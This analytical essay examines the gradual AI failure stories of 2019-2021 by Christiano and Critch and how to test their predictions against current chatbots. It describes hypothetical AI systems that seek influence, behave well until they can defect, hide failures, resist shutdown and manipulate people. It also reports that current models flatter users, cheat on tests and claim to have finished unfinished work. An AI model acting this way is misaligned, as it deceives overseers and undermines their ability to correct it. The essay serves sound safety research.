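# What the gradual AI failure stories of 2019–2021 predicted for today's systems

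## The early stories of gradual AI failure and the dispute over them

In a gradual-failure story, humans lose control of the future over years, through wide use of artificial intelligence rather than one system's sudden takeover. Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and a few other AI safety researchers wrote the best-known examples between 2019 and 2021. They posted them on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked sites where much of the field discussed its ideas publicly. The texts, which the researchers themselves called stories, are prose scenarios with little mathematics and hardly any dates.

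Christiano was responding to an older picture of AI catastrophe, which people in the field associate with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that picture, a single system improves very quickly, surprises its makers and overpowers everyone else. *What just happened?*, a 2026 history of alignment research, treats Christiano's 2019 story as a milestone in the field's shift in attention towards more gradual threats.

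### The four texts

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019. In Part I, AI makes society far better at pursuing goals that can be measured, and human intentions gradually lose their influence over events. In Part II, some AI systems behave well because good behaviour gains them influence, and they stop behaving well once humans could no longer recover from the result. He called the two endings going out "with a whimper" and going out "with a bang". He thought these would be the most important problems if researchers failed to solve "intent alignment", roughly getting an AI system to try to do what people want.

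Sam Clarke found Part I the more confusing half and spent about 70 hours on it, mostly during a summer fellowship at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, posted on 20 September, Clarke (2020) asked why people would not notice the trouble and turn back, a question Christiano had left largely open. Clarke answered with five routes to lock-in, a state that people can no longer reverse even if they recognise it as bad. Claims that appear only in this commentary are Clarke's, not Christiano's.

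In March 2021 Critch followed with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a set of stories in which humanity dies out and no single person or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" means that power lies with many actors. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues in the same direction no matter which people, firms or machines carry out its steps. Critch's main example is competitive pressure on companies to produce more. Some of the stories are sudden rather than gradual, including one in which a malfunctioning detection system sets off a war.

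Critch's post reminded Christiano of a draft he had left unpublished for a few months, which he posted on 7 April 2021 as *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. It describes an automated economy that humans can judge only by its results, which look excellent until the systems for detecting problems break down. Christiano deliberately made alignment somewhat harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so the story was not his best guess.

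### Training, proxies and Goodhart's law

Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. They score the network's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After enough rounds, the network reliably produces the kind of output that scored well, whether or not anyone intended it.

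The scores are mostly proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives everyday examples from AI development. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code. When a system scores highly in a way its makers did not intend, researchers call it reward hacking.

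People had trouble with proxies long before AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control things. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the version now in common use: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a school uses test scores to measure how much its pupils learn. While the scores have no consequences, they track learning fairly well. But if the head teacher ties teachers' pay to the scores, teachers stop teaching whatever the test leaves out and drill the rest, and scores rise without any improvement in learning.

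The link between score and learning can break in several ways, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four. Applied to the school, they look like this:

- **Regressional:** whoever picks out the top scorers also picks out pupils who were lucky on the day.
- **Extremal:** a school with scores far beyond the usual range may be so unlike other schools that the old link no longer holds there.
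- **Causal:** coaching in test technique raises scores by a path that does not run through learning.
- **Adversarial:** a teacher with a bonus at stake alters the answer sheets.

Manheim and Garrabrant thought the problem especially serious for AI, because the damage depends on how much power goes into pushing the proxy up.

Pursuing a proxy can help as well as hurt, though, depending on the starting point and on how far the neglected part can fall. Neth gives an example in which the true value of a situation is x + y, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. In the school, x could be tested skill and y everything else that pupils ought to learn. Maximising x alone brings x to about 4.25 and y to zero, for a total of about 4.25. A school that began at x = 3 and y = 3, with a total of 6, ends up much worse off. A school that began at x = 2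 and y = 2, with a total of 4, ends up slightly better off. An AI system can likewise be useful and badly aimed at once, which is part of why people can look at the same chatbots and disagree about the stories.

### Alignment and takeoff

Christiano defined intent alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (April 2018), a year before the first story. By his definition, an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described the stereotypical bad case as a system whose goals conflict with humanity's, perhaps one trying to maximize the number of paperclips in the long run.

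Christiano called his own definition extremely imprecise because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine. A system's motives need not match the score it trained on. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but humans do not spend their lives maximising their number of descendants. This imprecision makes individual incidents hard to classify. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan may have misjudged the plan or picked up a habit of pleasing people, and the praise reads the same either way.

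Two further terms, outer and inner alignment, distinguish alignment failures by where they arise. Suppose developers train an assistant on user ratings. If it learns to pursue high ratings, even by flattering users, it has learned the objective the developers chose, but that objective was the wrong one. This is a failure of outer alignment. If the assistant instead learns some unrelated goal, and collects good ratings only until it has enough power to act on that goal, the failure is one of inner alignment, because the system's goal is not the one the developers trained for.

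The "outer" in the title of Christiano's 2021 story refers to this distinction. In the story, inner alignment turns out to be a surprisingly small problem, and the systems keep trying to make things look good by human standards, as they were trained to do. Christiano thought a story with treacherous systems would go similarly, except that the failure would usually come somewhat earlier.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from making the world somewhat strange to transforming it completely. This takes weeks or months in a fast takeoff and years in a slow one, during which many firms and governments use powerful AI. In 2021 Christiano guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years, and he centred the story on a three-year version that felt a bit fast to him. Even a slow takeoff would be fast by historical standards. Clarke quotes him as expecting something like the Industrial Revolution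 at 10 to 100 times the speed.

The 2019 story depends on reasonably broad use of AI, and Christiano wrote that this becomes less likely the faster progress goes. With a fast enough takeoff, he expected something closer to the older picture, with the same basic problems occurring inside one laboratory. Critch cared less about speed. He sorted his stories into slow and fast ones but asked readers not to focus on the difference.

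*What just happened?* concludes that Christiano was right to argue for a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky originally predicted. This lends some support to the setting of the gradual stories, but it does not settle whether the failures they describe will follow.

### The dispute

Chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) are now in everyday use, and people draw opposite conclusions from these systems about the stories of gradual AI failure.

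One side says the stories are coming true, citing flattery and cheating by models. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, described flattery so bad that developers withdrew models they had released. Rogero found that models increasingly cheat on tests, for instance by writing code that produces the expected answers without doing the work. The evidence is mixed, however, on whether more capable models cheat more often. Sören Mindermann, scientific lead of the first International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* that misalignment was no longer hypothetical and was starting to happen in the real world.

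Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. In his experience, their ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it. He thinks stronger versions of this tendency could lead to a takeover along the lines of Christiano's 2021 story. But he attributes the current behaviour to a mix of habits from badly graded training, doubts that it reflects coherent hidden goals, and gave about 70% odds that the specific problems he saw would be greatly reduced within a year.

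Critics of the stories point to assistants that are useful and mostly follow instructions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that language models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. They add that millions of people use these systems daily and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting against humanity. On this view, the stories' predictions were wrong. A harsher criticism is that the stories can't be proved wrong, because their defenders can fit any observation to them.

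Barnett and his co-authors, who run an AI company, were arguing against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rather than Christiano's stories. Those stories contain long periods in which AI systems are helpful and people get richer, so obedient assistants are weaker evidence against his view than against the view that alien minds will turn on humanity. Barnett and his co-authors also name flattery and reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already show them.

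Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, fits neither camp. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he writes that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, and that researchers do not see very significant scheming or collusion. He also thinks that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes and that society shows no sign of preparing.

There is less disagreement here about what current systems do than the slogans suggest. Much of the quarrel is over what the stories committed their authors to, and there a small difference in wording matters a great deal. Take two invented statements:

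- "AI systems will falsify company accounts."
- "Once AI systems run most of the economy, they will falsify company accounts."

Suppose auditors examine a thousand firms where an AI system keeps the books today, and every set of accounts is honest. That is evidence against the unconditional statement, and each further year of clean audits strengthens it. It is very weak evidence about the conditional one, because people still run most of the economy and can still check the books. If the auditors instead find forty sets of false accounts, the unconditional statement has come true, but the conditional one has not, since the forty may be the work of clumsy systems that firms will replace long before AI runs most of the economy.

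The conditional prediction can't be tested directly until AI runs most of the economy. Before then, the best anyone can do is look for a smaller setting where the reason behind the prediction already applies. If the reason is that no human will be able to follow the accounts, it would already be worth auditing a single firm whose accounts no human can follow. If AI never runs most of the economy, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right, so the complaint that these stories are untestable has some force.

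Clarke read Part I of the 2019 story as a conditional claim about a world in which AI is "responsible for" a very large share of the economy. Christiano's post does not state that assumption outright. Clarke inferred it from one of Christiano's comments and from the story itself, in which AI systems run corporations, law enforcement and legislation.

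## How to extract a prediction from a story

Clarke had to work out what Part I assumes about the economy, and another careful reader might have reached a different answer. Anyone who checks these stories against events has to make dozens of such choices. The procedure below still requires those choices, but has the reader write each one down before looking at the evidence.

### Collecting the texts

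The first step is to choose a cut-off date and exclude anything the authors wrote after it. For these stories, 31 December 2021 works well. Critch posted on 31 March 2021 and Christiano followed a week later, so this date allows almost nine months of discussion of even the latest story. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months after the cut-off, so the authors could not have adjusted their claims to fit the chatbots that people now use to test them.

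Christiano's AXRP interview of 2 December 2021 falls just within the 2021 cutoff, but a comment he added under the 2019 post about four years after publication does not. The comment explains how a system that wanted paperclips could still do well in training. It is helpful and seems consistent with the post, but it belongs on a separate list with other material that may reflect a later interpretation.

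Authors' earlier comments count, because they sometimes change what a sentence means. Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019) ends with humanity spreading through the stars while its present values are only one force among many. When the researcher Carl Shulman objected in the comments that Christiano's phrasing hid the prospect of robot armies, Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading about the pace and said its last sentence was the worst offender. He wrote that the period he was describing could look very brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) in 2050, he added, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. Most people who read only the post would picture a decline over centuries.

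Authors can also edit their posts on LessWrong, so the next step is to compare the current text with archived copies and with passages that readers quoted at the time. Wei Dai, a regular commenter, suggested that Christiano connect his influence-seeking systems to "daemons", an older term for much the same idea. The post's opening now mentions "optimization daemons", a phrase Christiano probably added after that suggestion.

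In "What failure looks like", Paul Christiano meant "influence" to include control of the military. A Vox article took it to mean influence over other people, and he said he should change the word, but it is still there. Someone extracting predictions from the story without knowing this will look for the wrong thing.

The website on which someone reads a story can affect whether they notice its stated scope. Dai at first missed the line that limits the post to failures of intent alignment, partly because of a formatting bug on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong posts.

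### The coding sheet

The coder splits the text into single statements and fills in five columns for each: the condition, the predicted event, the strength of the wording, the time given, and whether the statement is a forecast, an illustration or an assumption. A forecast is something the author expects if the condition holds. An illustration is one example of how the event might happen, and an assumption is something the author takes as given so the story can proceed.

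Conditions often appear far from the statements they apply to. Christiano limited the whole 2019 post to worlds in which people fail to solve intent alignment, so that condition applies to every row from the post, even where he wrote a plain "will".

Some statements give a coder almost nothing to put in the event column. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, reread the 2019 post for the examples of influence-seeking systems he remembered and found it "all very vague". Where it describes automated systems that "go off the rails in response to some local shock", he couldn't tell what the systems would be doing or how to distinguish a shock people could recover from from one they couldn't. He lowered his confidence in the scenario as a result. A coder should keep such a statement on the sheet and mark it as untestable, because supplying an event Christiano didn't name would make his record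 look more definite than it is.

It is best to record how strongly an author makes a prediction in the author's own words, not as a percentage. In 2019, Christiano distinguished between what "will" happen, what "will likely" happen, what is "very plausible" and what "may" happen, and treating these as equally strong loses information. The 2021 stories are harder to code because both authors narrate in the present tense. For example, Christiano wrote in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* that "ML [machine learning] starts running factories". A novelist would write the same way without expecting the events to happen, so the coder has to judge the strength from what the author said about the story as a whole.

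The time column mostly gives the order of events, in phrases such as "early in the trajectory", "for a while" or "eventually". Exact numbers can mislead. In one of Critch's fast stories, five software-run organisations that trade with human companies exist by day 30, and by day 150 such organisations have deals with almost every major company. The dates are illustrative, so it shouldn't count against his prediction if the real figure is day 400.

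On AXRP, Christiano put the chance that AI could do most human tasks much faster, and go on to take over most jobs, at 5–10% within 10 years, about 25% within 20 and about 50% within 40. These estimates need their own rows because he did not attach them to either story, but they are still a useful check on how soon he thought such a world might arrive. At the end of 2021 he thought it was probably more than twenty years away, so its absence in 2026 does not show that his forecast was wrong.

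Two people should fill in the sheet separately and then compare. Raw agreement makes coders look better than they are, because people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the share of statements on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders sort 60 statements by kind and agree on 48, so pₒ is 0.80. If each of them labels 50% as forecasts, 30% as illustrations and 20% as assumptions, pₑ is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. Kappa is then about 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

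The reasons two coders disagree are more informative than how often they disagree. If one overlooked a word, they can correct the sheet, but if the text supports both codings, they should keep both and work out the verdict under each.

### How the authors described their own stories

Near the end of *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely". In the comments, he added that his median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The post described what he thought most likely if they didn't. He deliberately chose a scenario close to business as usual, without a very fast takeoff or a war, so that readers could separate doubts about whether there is any risk from doubts about things that would make it worse.

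On AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, taking into account the chance that it never happens. If he knew that people had definitely messed up alignment as badly as possible, he would put the loss close to 100%. Quoting his gloomy story without saying that it assumes alignment fails therefore makes him sound far more pessimistic than he was.

He claimed even less for the 2021 story. He wrote that it "isn't intended to be a particularly great story" and called it the latest in a long series of gradually improving attempts. He had deliberately skewed it on three axes (alignment, society's competence and the outcome) and placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each, meaning that only 10–20% of the futures he had in mind would be at least as extreme in that direction. If the three axes were independent, between 1 in 1,000 and 1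 in 125 of those futures would be that extreme on all three. They aren't independent, since a harder alignment problem makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely, so the figure is only a rough guide to how far the story is from a forecast.

Christiano also doubted that society would be as competent and unified as it is in the 2021 story. He thought there was a likely family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier, with AI "committing fraud and stealing from people all over the place". So if AI fraud got out of hand next year, the story's orderly world would look wrong, but Christiano would not have been surprised.

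Critch declined to take a position on how fast his stories could play out, but he found it plausible at any speed that many AI-enabled actors would be trading or fighting with each other. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he also told his main story several times with the details changed, which makes his prediction easier to extract. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In one version the automated companies stop using human-run banks, and in another some banks automate themselves to keep up. These changing details illustrate the claim he kept in every version, that competition to produce more leads to more automation and less human control, and eventually to human extinction.

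When scoring a story, a wrong detail in an illustration should count only slightly against the author. If several automated pension funds run off with their customers' money but no automated corporation ever does, Christiano's example will have been wrong, but his general claim will have held up. A correct detail should count only slightly in the author's favor, because an author who offers a dozen examples will probably get one or two right, possibly for reasons unrelated to the argument.

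A story's general claims should be open to refutation even if its details are treated only as examples. Otherwise, this way of reading would shield the story from refutation. If influence-seeking systems ran thousands of firms for decades, with plenty of opportunities to turn on their owners, and none ever did, that would be strong evidence against Christiano's general claim, whether or not his specific examples came true.

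### One sentence, two codings

Christiano wrote in Part II of the 2019 story that "from time to time AI systems may fail catastrophically". His two examples were an automated corporation that may "just take the money and run" and a law enforcement system that may start seizing resources and resist being shut down.

Three of the columns are fairly easy to fill in. The wording is "may". For the time, the sentence gives a frequency but no date, though the surrounding paragraphs narrow it down. Christiano placed these failures after influence-seeking systems have begun making themselves useful but while people can still recover. The sentence is a forecast, and the corporation and the police system are illustrations.

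The condition and the event are harder to code. Coded narrowly, Christiano's prediction is about influence-seeking systems in positions of real power, because the paragraph just before it describes how such systems gain influence by being useful. It can also be coded broadly, as a prediction about AI systems in general, because he wrote "AI systems" without qualification and added that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. Under both codings, the prediction applies only if people have not solved intent alignment.

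| Column | Narrow coding | Broad coding |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Influence-seeking systems hold posts such as running a company | AI systems are in broad use |
| Event | A system abruptly turns on the people it serves, by taking resources or resisting shutdown | A system fails completely at its job, for whatever reason |
| Wording | "may" | "may" |
| Time | Now and then, while people can still recover | Now and then, while people can still recover |
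| Kind | Forecast | Forecast |

Greenblatt's 2026 article for Redwood Research describes AI systems that stop working early and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. On the narrow coding, this has almost no bearing on the prediction, which isn't due yet because an assistant that abandons a programming task is not running a company. On the broad coding, the prediction is due, and a coder could fairly say that it has come true, since the assistant failed at its job and hid the failure. The prediction would deserve little credit, though, because almost everyone expected AI systems to fail sometimes.

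Reading the condition broadly and the event narrowly gives a third verdict. The prediction is due, but nothing in Greenblatt's description resembles a corporation taking the money and running, so the evidence counts slightly against it. It counts only slightly because Christiano wrote "may" and allowed that people who were good at catching small failures might never see a medium-sized warning shot, a harmful but recoverable failure that could prompt a response.

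The narrow event is the better reading, because in both of Christiano's examples the system takes something and people have trouble stopping it, and "catastrophically" is a strange word for unfinished code. The choice of condition is less clear-cut. A coder who settles these questions only after reading Greenblatt can reach any of the three verdicts, which is the main reason to fill in the sheet before looking at the evidence.

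### Common errors

People often drop the word "eventually". Christiano wrote that corporations "will deliver value to consumers as measured by profit", and that eventually this will mostly mean manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. He expected useful service first and widespread abuse later, so neither a company whose AI serves its customers well nor a single manipulative app settles much, though either can seem decisive if "eventually" is left out.

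Another mistake is to treat an assumption as a forecast. Christiano's 2021 story assumes that inner alignment plays a small role and that machine learning works well enough over long periods that companies have to use it to stay competitive. If either assumption is false, the story doesn't apply, and later events can't count for or against it. For example, if developers discover that their systems have been hiding goals of their own, that wouldn't mean Christiano made a false prediction.

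Merging several authors' stories is also a mistake, because the composite can contain predictions that none of them made. Barnett and colleagues complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and "no single text" to respond to. This does make criticism harder, but a composite makes the problem worse. For example, Critch describes automated companies that use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people need to survive. Christiano told Shulman that in Part I, where badly specified goals are the only problem, he did not see robot armies as a short-term concern, and that developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people. Someone who combines the two might conclude that Christiano expected measurable goals alone to lead quickly to mass death, which is close to the opposite of what he wrote.

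## What the 2019 story about measurable goals predicted

Most of the claims in Part I of *What failure looks like* form a single causal chain. A reader can accept the earlier claims and reject the later ones, as several of the people who argued with Christiano did.

### The causal chain

Christiano argued that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice, for example, can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't do this, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. The helper has to understand why the advice should lead to a good outcome. Christiano saw the same difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between increasing people's wealth on paper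 and increasing their actual control over resources.

Easily measured goals were already easier to pursue than other goals in 2019, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann asked why powerful AI would make matters worse. Organisations already chase what is easy to measure, he argued, and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano replied that "ML" mostly refers to a few techniques that either try many things and do more of what works, or consider many things and do whatever they predict will work. He agreed that AI doesn't have to work this way. His prediction therefore depends on how AI is built, and AI built differently might not widen the gap.

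Christiano's prediction is also about the gap between how much AI improves measured results and how much it improves real ones. It would still hold if AI made police forces better at preventing crime, provided AI improved their ability to lower the reported figures even more.

In the third link, institutions use AI to pursue proxies. Christiano gave four examples. Corporations end up manipulating their customers. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies and sometimes try to use the money to change the world, but eventually their advisers just manipulate them into thinking they have. Police forces bring down complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens. Lawmakers pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually the laws seem to work because people can no longer perceive the problems.

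Something like this can happen with humans in charge. Clarke's example is CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity, which influences officers' pay and promotion. Clarke writes that it made cities much safer at first, but that officers later under-reported crime to keep the figures down. In one year the reported crime rate in New York was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are only a rough guide.

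In the fourth link, people notice that a proxy has gone wrong, improve it, and add restrictions to prevent manipulation and abuse. Christiano expected this to work "for a while".

The fifth link is the most important, though Christiano gave it only one sentence. As the world becomes more complex, finding the right patch becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people use trial and error for that too, which requires a score. Suppose a city discovers that its police system has been hiding complaints, and buys a second system to audit the first. If the city scores the second system by how satisfied officials are with its reports, that score is a new proxy with the same weakness as the old one, and the city now has to audit the second system too.

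Finally, attempts to fix the problem meet resistance from what Christiano called "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Some countries may really slow down, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Populist movements push for reform but don't aim at the right things. There may never be a moment when most people agree that the world has gone badly wrong, and humans eventually lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

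### What people would see early on

Three of Christiano's predictions concern the early part of this process: patches work, people get richer, and informed people disagree about whether anything is wrong. He thought the disagreement would be reasonable. In the short term, AI systems taking control from humans would look much like corporate lobbyists or managers who serve themselves at their employers' expense. People could fairly ask whether the systems' goals were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

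The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in a comment on *What failure looks like* whether it described a future catastrophe or just current events. In a later summary, Clarke also said the story was not very different from the present, and suggested imagining today's powerful corporations and states replaced by machines with similar objectives.

This makes the early predictions easy to satisfy. Someone who thinks people will keep patching their AI systems successfully forever also expects working patches, rising wealth and arguments among experts. The two views differ only at the fifth link, so a successful patch is weak evidence for one over the other. It would be more informative to know whether patches are getting harder to find, and whether people can still judge a patch without relying on another AI system.

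A pseudonymous LessWrong user, Grue_Slinky, argued from history that the patches would keep working. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019) tells the story of George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm in the late 1940s. The algorithm finds the best solution to problems in which the goal and the constraints are linear, and early computers made it practical. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet. After carefully collecting the data, he told his wife to serve whatever the computer recommended. The recommendation included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and followed a common-sense diet.

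Grue_Slinky thought this was typical of new methods. People try them on everything, notice where they give silly answers, and stop using them there, usually without much harm. People mostly used computers for problems they really wanted to solve, although someone in 1950 might have worried that computers would make people forget about love, honour and justice because nobody can reduce them to arithmetic.

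One reader replied that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he was free to ignore. Systems that act on their own can do damage before anyone notices a mistake. Dantzig could also recognise a bad answer, such as 500 gallons of vinegar, at a glance. His experience is good evidence for Christiano's fourth link, where people spot failures and fix them, but it provides little evidence about the fifth, where the answers look fine and people can't follow the reasoning behind them.

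Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected people to solve the Part I problem by default, because they could use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman thought halfway outcomes were unstable. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If they had lost the power to undo it, he expected them to lose nearly everything.

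Christiano accepted part of this. He thought that even in futures where people fail, they would typically prevent the most overt disasters for a long time. An AI system that tampered with cameras to make the world look good would probably leave hints along the way, and a weaker system could catch them. He expected this protection to break down eventually, but quite late. So he expected to see no blatant AI sabotage for most of the story, even if it ended badly.

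### Which AI systems Christiano meant

The argument so far doesn't establish how powerful the AI systems have to be. The economic condition that Clarke read into Part I is based partly on a comment, cited in a footnote without its writer's name.

The comment is most likely a reply to Grue_Slinky. Its writer says that Part I applies only when AI is "responsible for" some very large fraction of the economy, and imagines more than 90%. Clarke puts the same phrase in quotation marks. But the writer refers to Christiano in the third person, so the condition and the 90% figure are almost certainly another reader's, not Christiano's. If this is the comment Clarke meant, Clarke adopted that reader's interpretation, which fits the story well.

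Christiano made his clearest statement about the systems in January 2021, when Richard Ngo published a critique of Part I. Ngo had read it as being about narrow AI, meaning systems that each do one kind of task and don't plan towards goals of their own. He thought such systems would be too limited to cause the trouble Christiano described. To hide a police force's failures, for instance, a system would have to stop surveys and studies from revealing them and overcome the objections of the people running that research. That sounded to Ngo like a general system with bad goals, which was already a familiar worry.

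Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to make any such distinction, saying, "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency." Ngo then asked whether Part I was also about the kind of system described in Part II, which has a detailed understanding of the world and can adapt its behaviour to achieve specific goals. Christiano answered yes.

Ngo saw a contradiction in this and asked why systems that understand the world, and so don't need trial and error, would favour measurable goals. Christiano replied that the developers are the ones using trial and error. The system understands what it is doing but its developers don't, so they can only try out systems and keep the ones that score well. This search can find a system that achieves a measurable goal, but has no obvious way to find one that achieves a goal nobody can measure.

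Christiano also said in the exchange that his story describes the period before AI causes explosive growth. He said he had left out what came afterwards because by then "the damage is irreversibly done", and he called this omission an error. He thought society might not invest heavily in alignment until 5 to 10 years before that growth, which would leave little time to fix anything.

Christiano was less definite about the systems' goals. He thought they might pursue the measurable objectives from their training, unrelated goals that arose during learning, or some mixture, and that it didn't matter much which. Ngo asked why he had then called Part I "You get what you measure". Christiano said that Part I is the case where people get what they measure and Part II is the case where they don't, although he expected a mishmash of both in reality.

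Ngo added a note to his critique saying he no longer fully endorsed the section on Part I. Clarke, who had made the same mistake, later explained in a short correction that the two parts differ in how systems apply what they learned in training to new situations. In Part I the systems have learned to produce high scores, while in Part II they have learned to seek influence and behave well until they no longer need to.

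These answers rule out much of the evidence people might offer. A simple algorithm that maximises clicks has no detailed understanding of the world, and Christiano told Ngo that Facebook's news feed did not steer the future in a meaningful sense. A system can meet this condition without meeting the economic one, if it understands the world in detail while people still run nearly all companies and governments.

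### Five routes to lock-in

Even if AI systems do pursue the wrong goals, people might notice and replace them. Clarke proposed five mechanisms that could prevent this.

The first is a collective action problem. A company that refuses to use a badly aimed but profitable AI system loses business to companies that use it, so each has a reason to go ahead even if all of them would be better off holding back. The second is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from the systems use their money to weaken the rules. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to restrain it.

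Christiano illustrated the effect of competition in an argument with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had suggested that a child monarch would probably do better with smarter advisers, and that research on people who act on others' behalf hadn't found smarter agents to be more troublesome. Christiano replied that the child is worse off once the neighbouring king gets much smarter advisers. The rivalry between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for the child to understand, so the child has to leave more and more decisions to advisers to keep up.

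Clarke's third mechanism is genuine ambiguity. AI systems will be raising the figures people use to judge how things are going, so anyone who thinks all is well will have plenty of statistics to cite, while critics may have only a vague sense that life isn't as good as it could be.

The fourth is dependency. Clarke asks what would happen if researchers found that using electricity would eventually make the future worse. People would probably modify the grid and dispute the research, but they wouldn't give up electricity. AI could be even harder to give up if most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, because society would have closed most of the schools that train human ones.

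In the fifth mechanism, the AI systems oppose correction, since switching them off would lower their scores. How they do it depends on how general they are. A police system scored on the number of complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain. A more general system could undermine leaders of a movement against it, or cut funding for research on better AI.

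Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there, and by 1872 the British had substantial influence over the country's future. Individual tribes gained from selling land for guns and metal tools, and the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of New Zealand for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once they were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

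This follows the same order of events as Part I, with wealth rising first and influence lost later. It is a less helpful example of proxies going wrong, because the British knew what they wanted and took it.

A commenter called Mau raised much the same difficulty about all five mechanisms, arguing that none of them leads to a permanent catastrophe through misaligned AI unless the AI systems seek power. Mau saw no reason why, without power-seeking, problems of competition or disagreement should be much worse in hundreds of years than they are now. In Mau's view, regulatory capture is mainly a problem of companies with bad intentions, and aligned AI wouldn't cure it. Mau accepted that dependency makes AI hard to abolish but argued that people need only repair it, as YouTube did when it changed its recommendation system from maximising clicks to learning from human feedback. The fifth mechanism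 already assumes that AI systems fight for control.

Clarke had anticipated part of this objection by presenting the first three mechanisms as reasons for growing dependence on AI and only the last two as reasons that dependence might become permanent. Christiano agreed with Mau about the main point. In a clarification that Mau quoted under *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that "misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in".

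One gap in Mau's argument is that people can only repair what they can recognise as broken. In Christiano's fifth link they lose that ability because the world has become too complex, which could happen without any system seeking power. But they would be stuck only until their understanding caught up, and it is hard to see why it never would unless something kept them from learning. The final loss of control therefore depends much more on power-seeking AI than the early predictions do, so those predictions could all come true without the catastrophe happening.

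Christiano thought AI would probably still make humans richer in absolute terms, and that the harm would be their shrinking share of influence over the future. Clarke thought Christiano had in mind a world better than today's, in which humans still have some say but use only a tiny part of the resources they could have had. A lasting rise in living standards would therefore not refute Part I.

### Ngo's rival prediction

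Once Christiano had explained which systems he meant, his disagreement with Ngo narrowed to which goals those systems would learn. Ngo distinguished two uses of feedback. Developers need millions of pieces of feedback to train a system, so each piece must be cheap. They also need feedback to judge whether the finished system is doing a good job, but they need far less of it, so it can be slow and expensive to collect. Another participant guessed that each piece could cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one used for training.

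Ngo expected people to use the second kind very thoroughly. Whole academic disciplines, with thousands of people working for years, might study the effects of the most powerful AI systems. A system that had learned to exploit training scores that are easy to compute would have had no training in fooling these researchers, so they would probably catch it.

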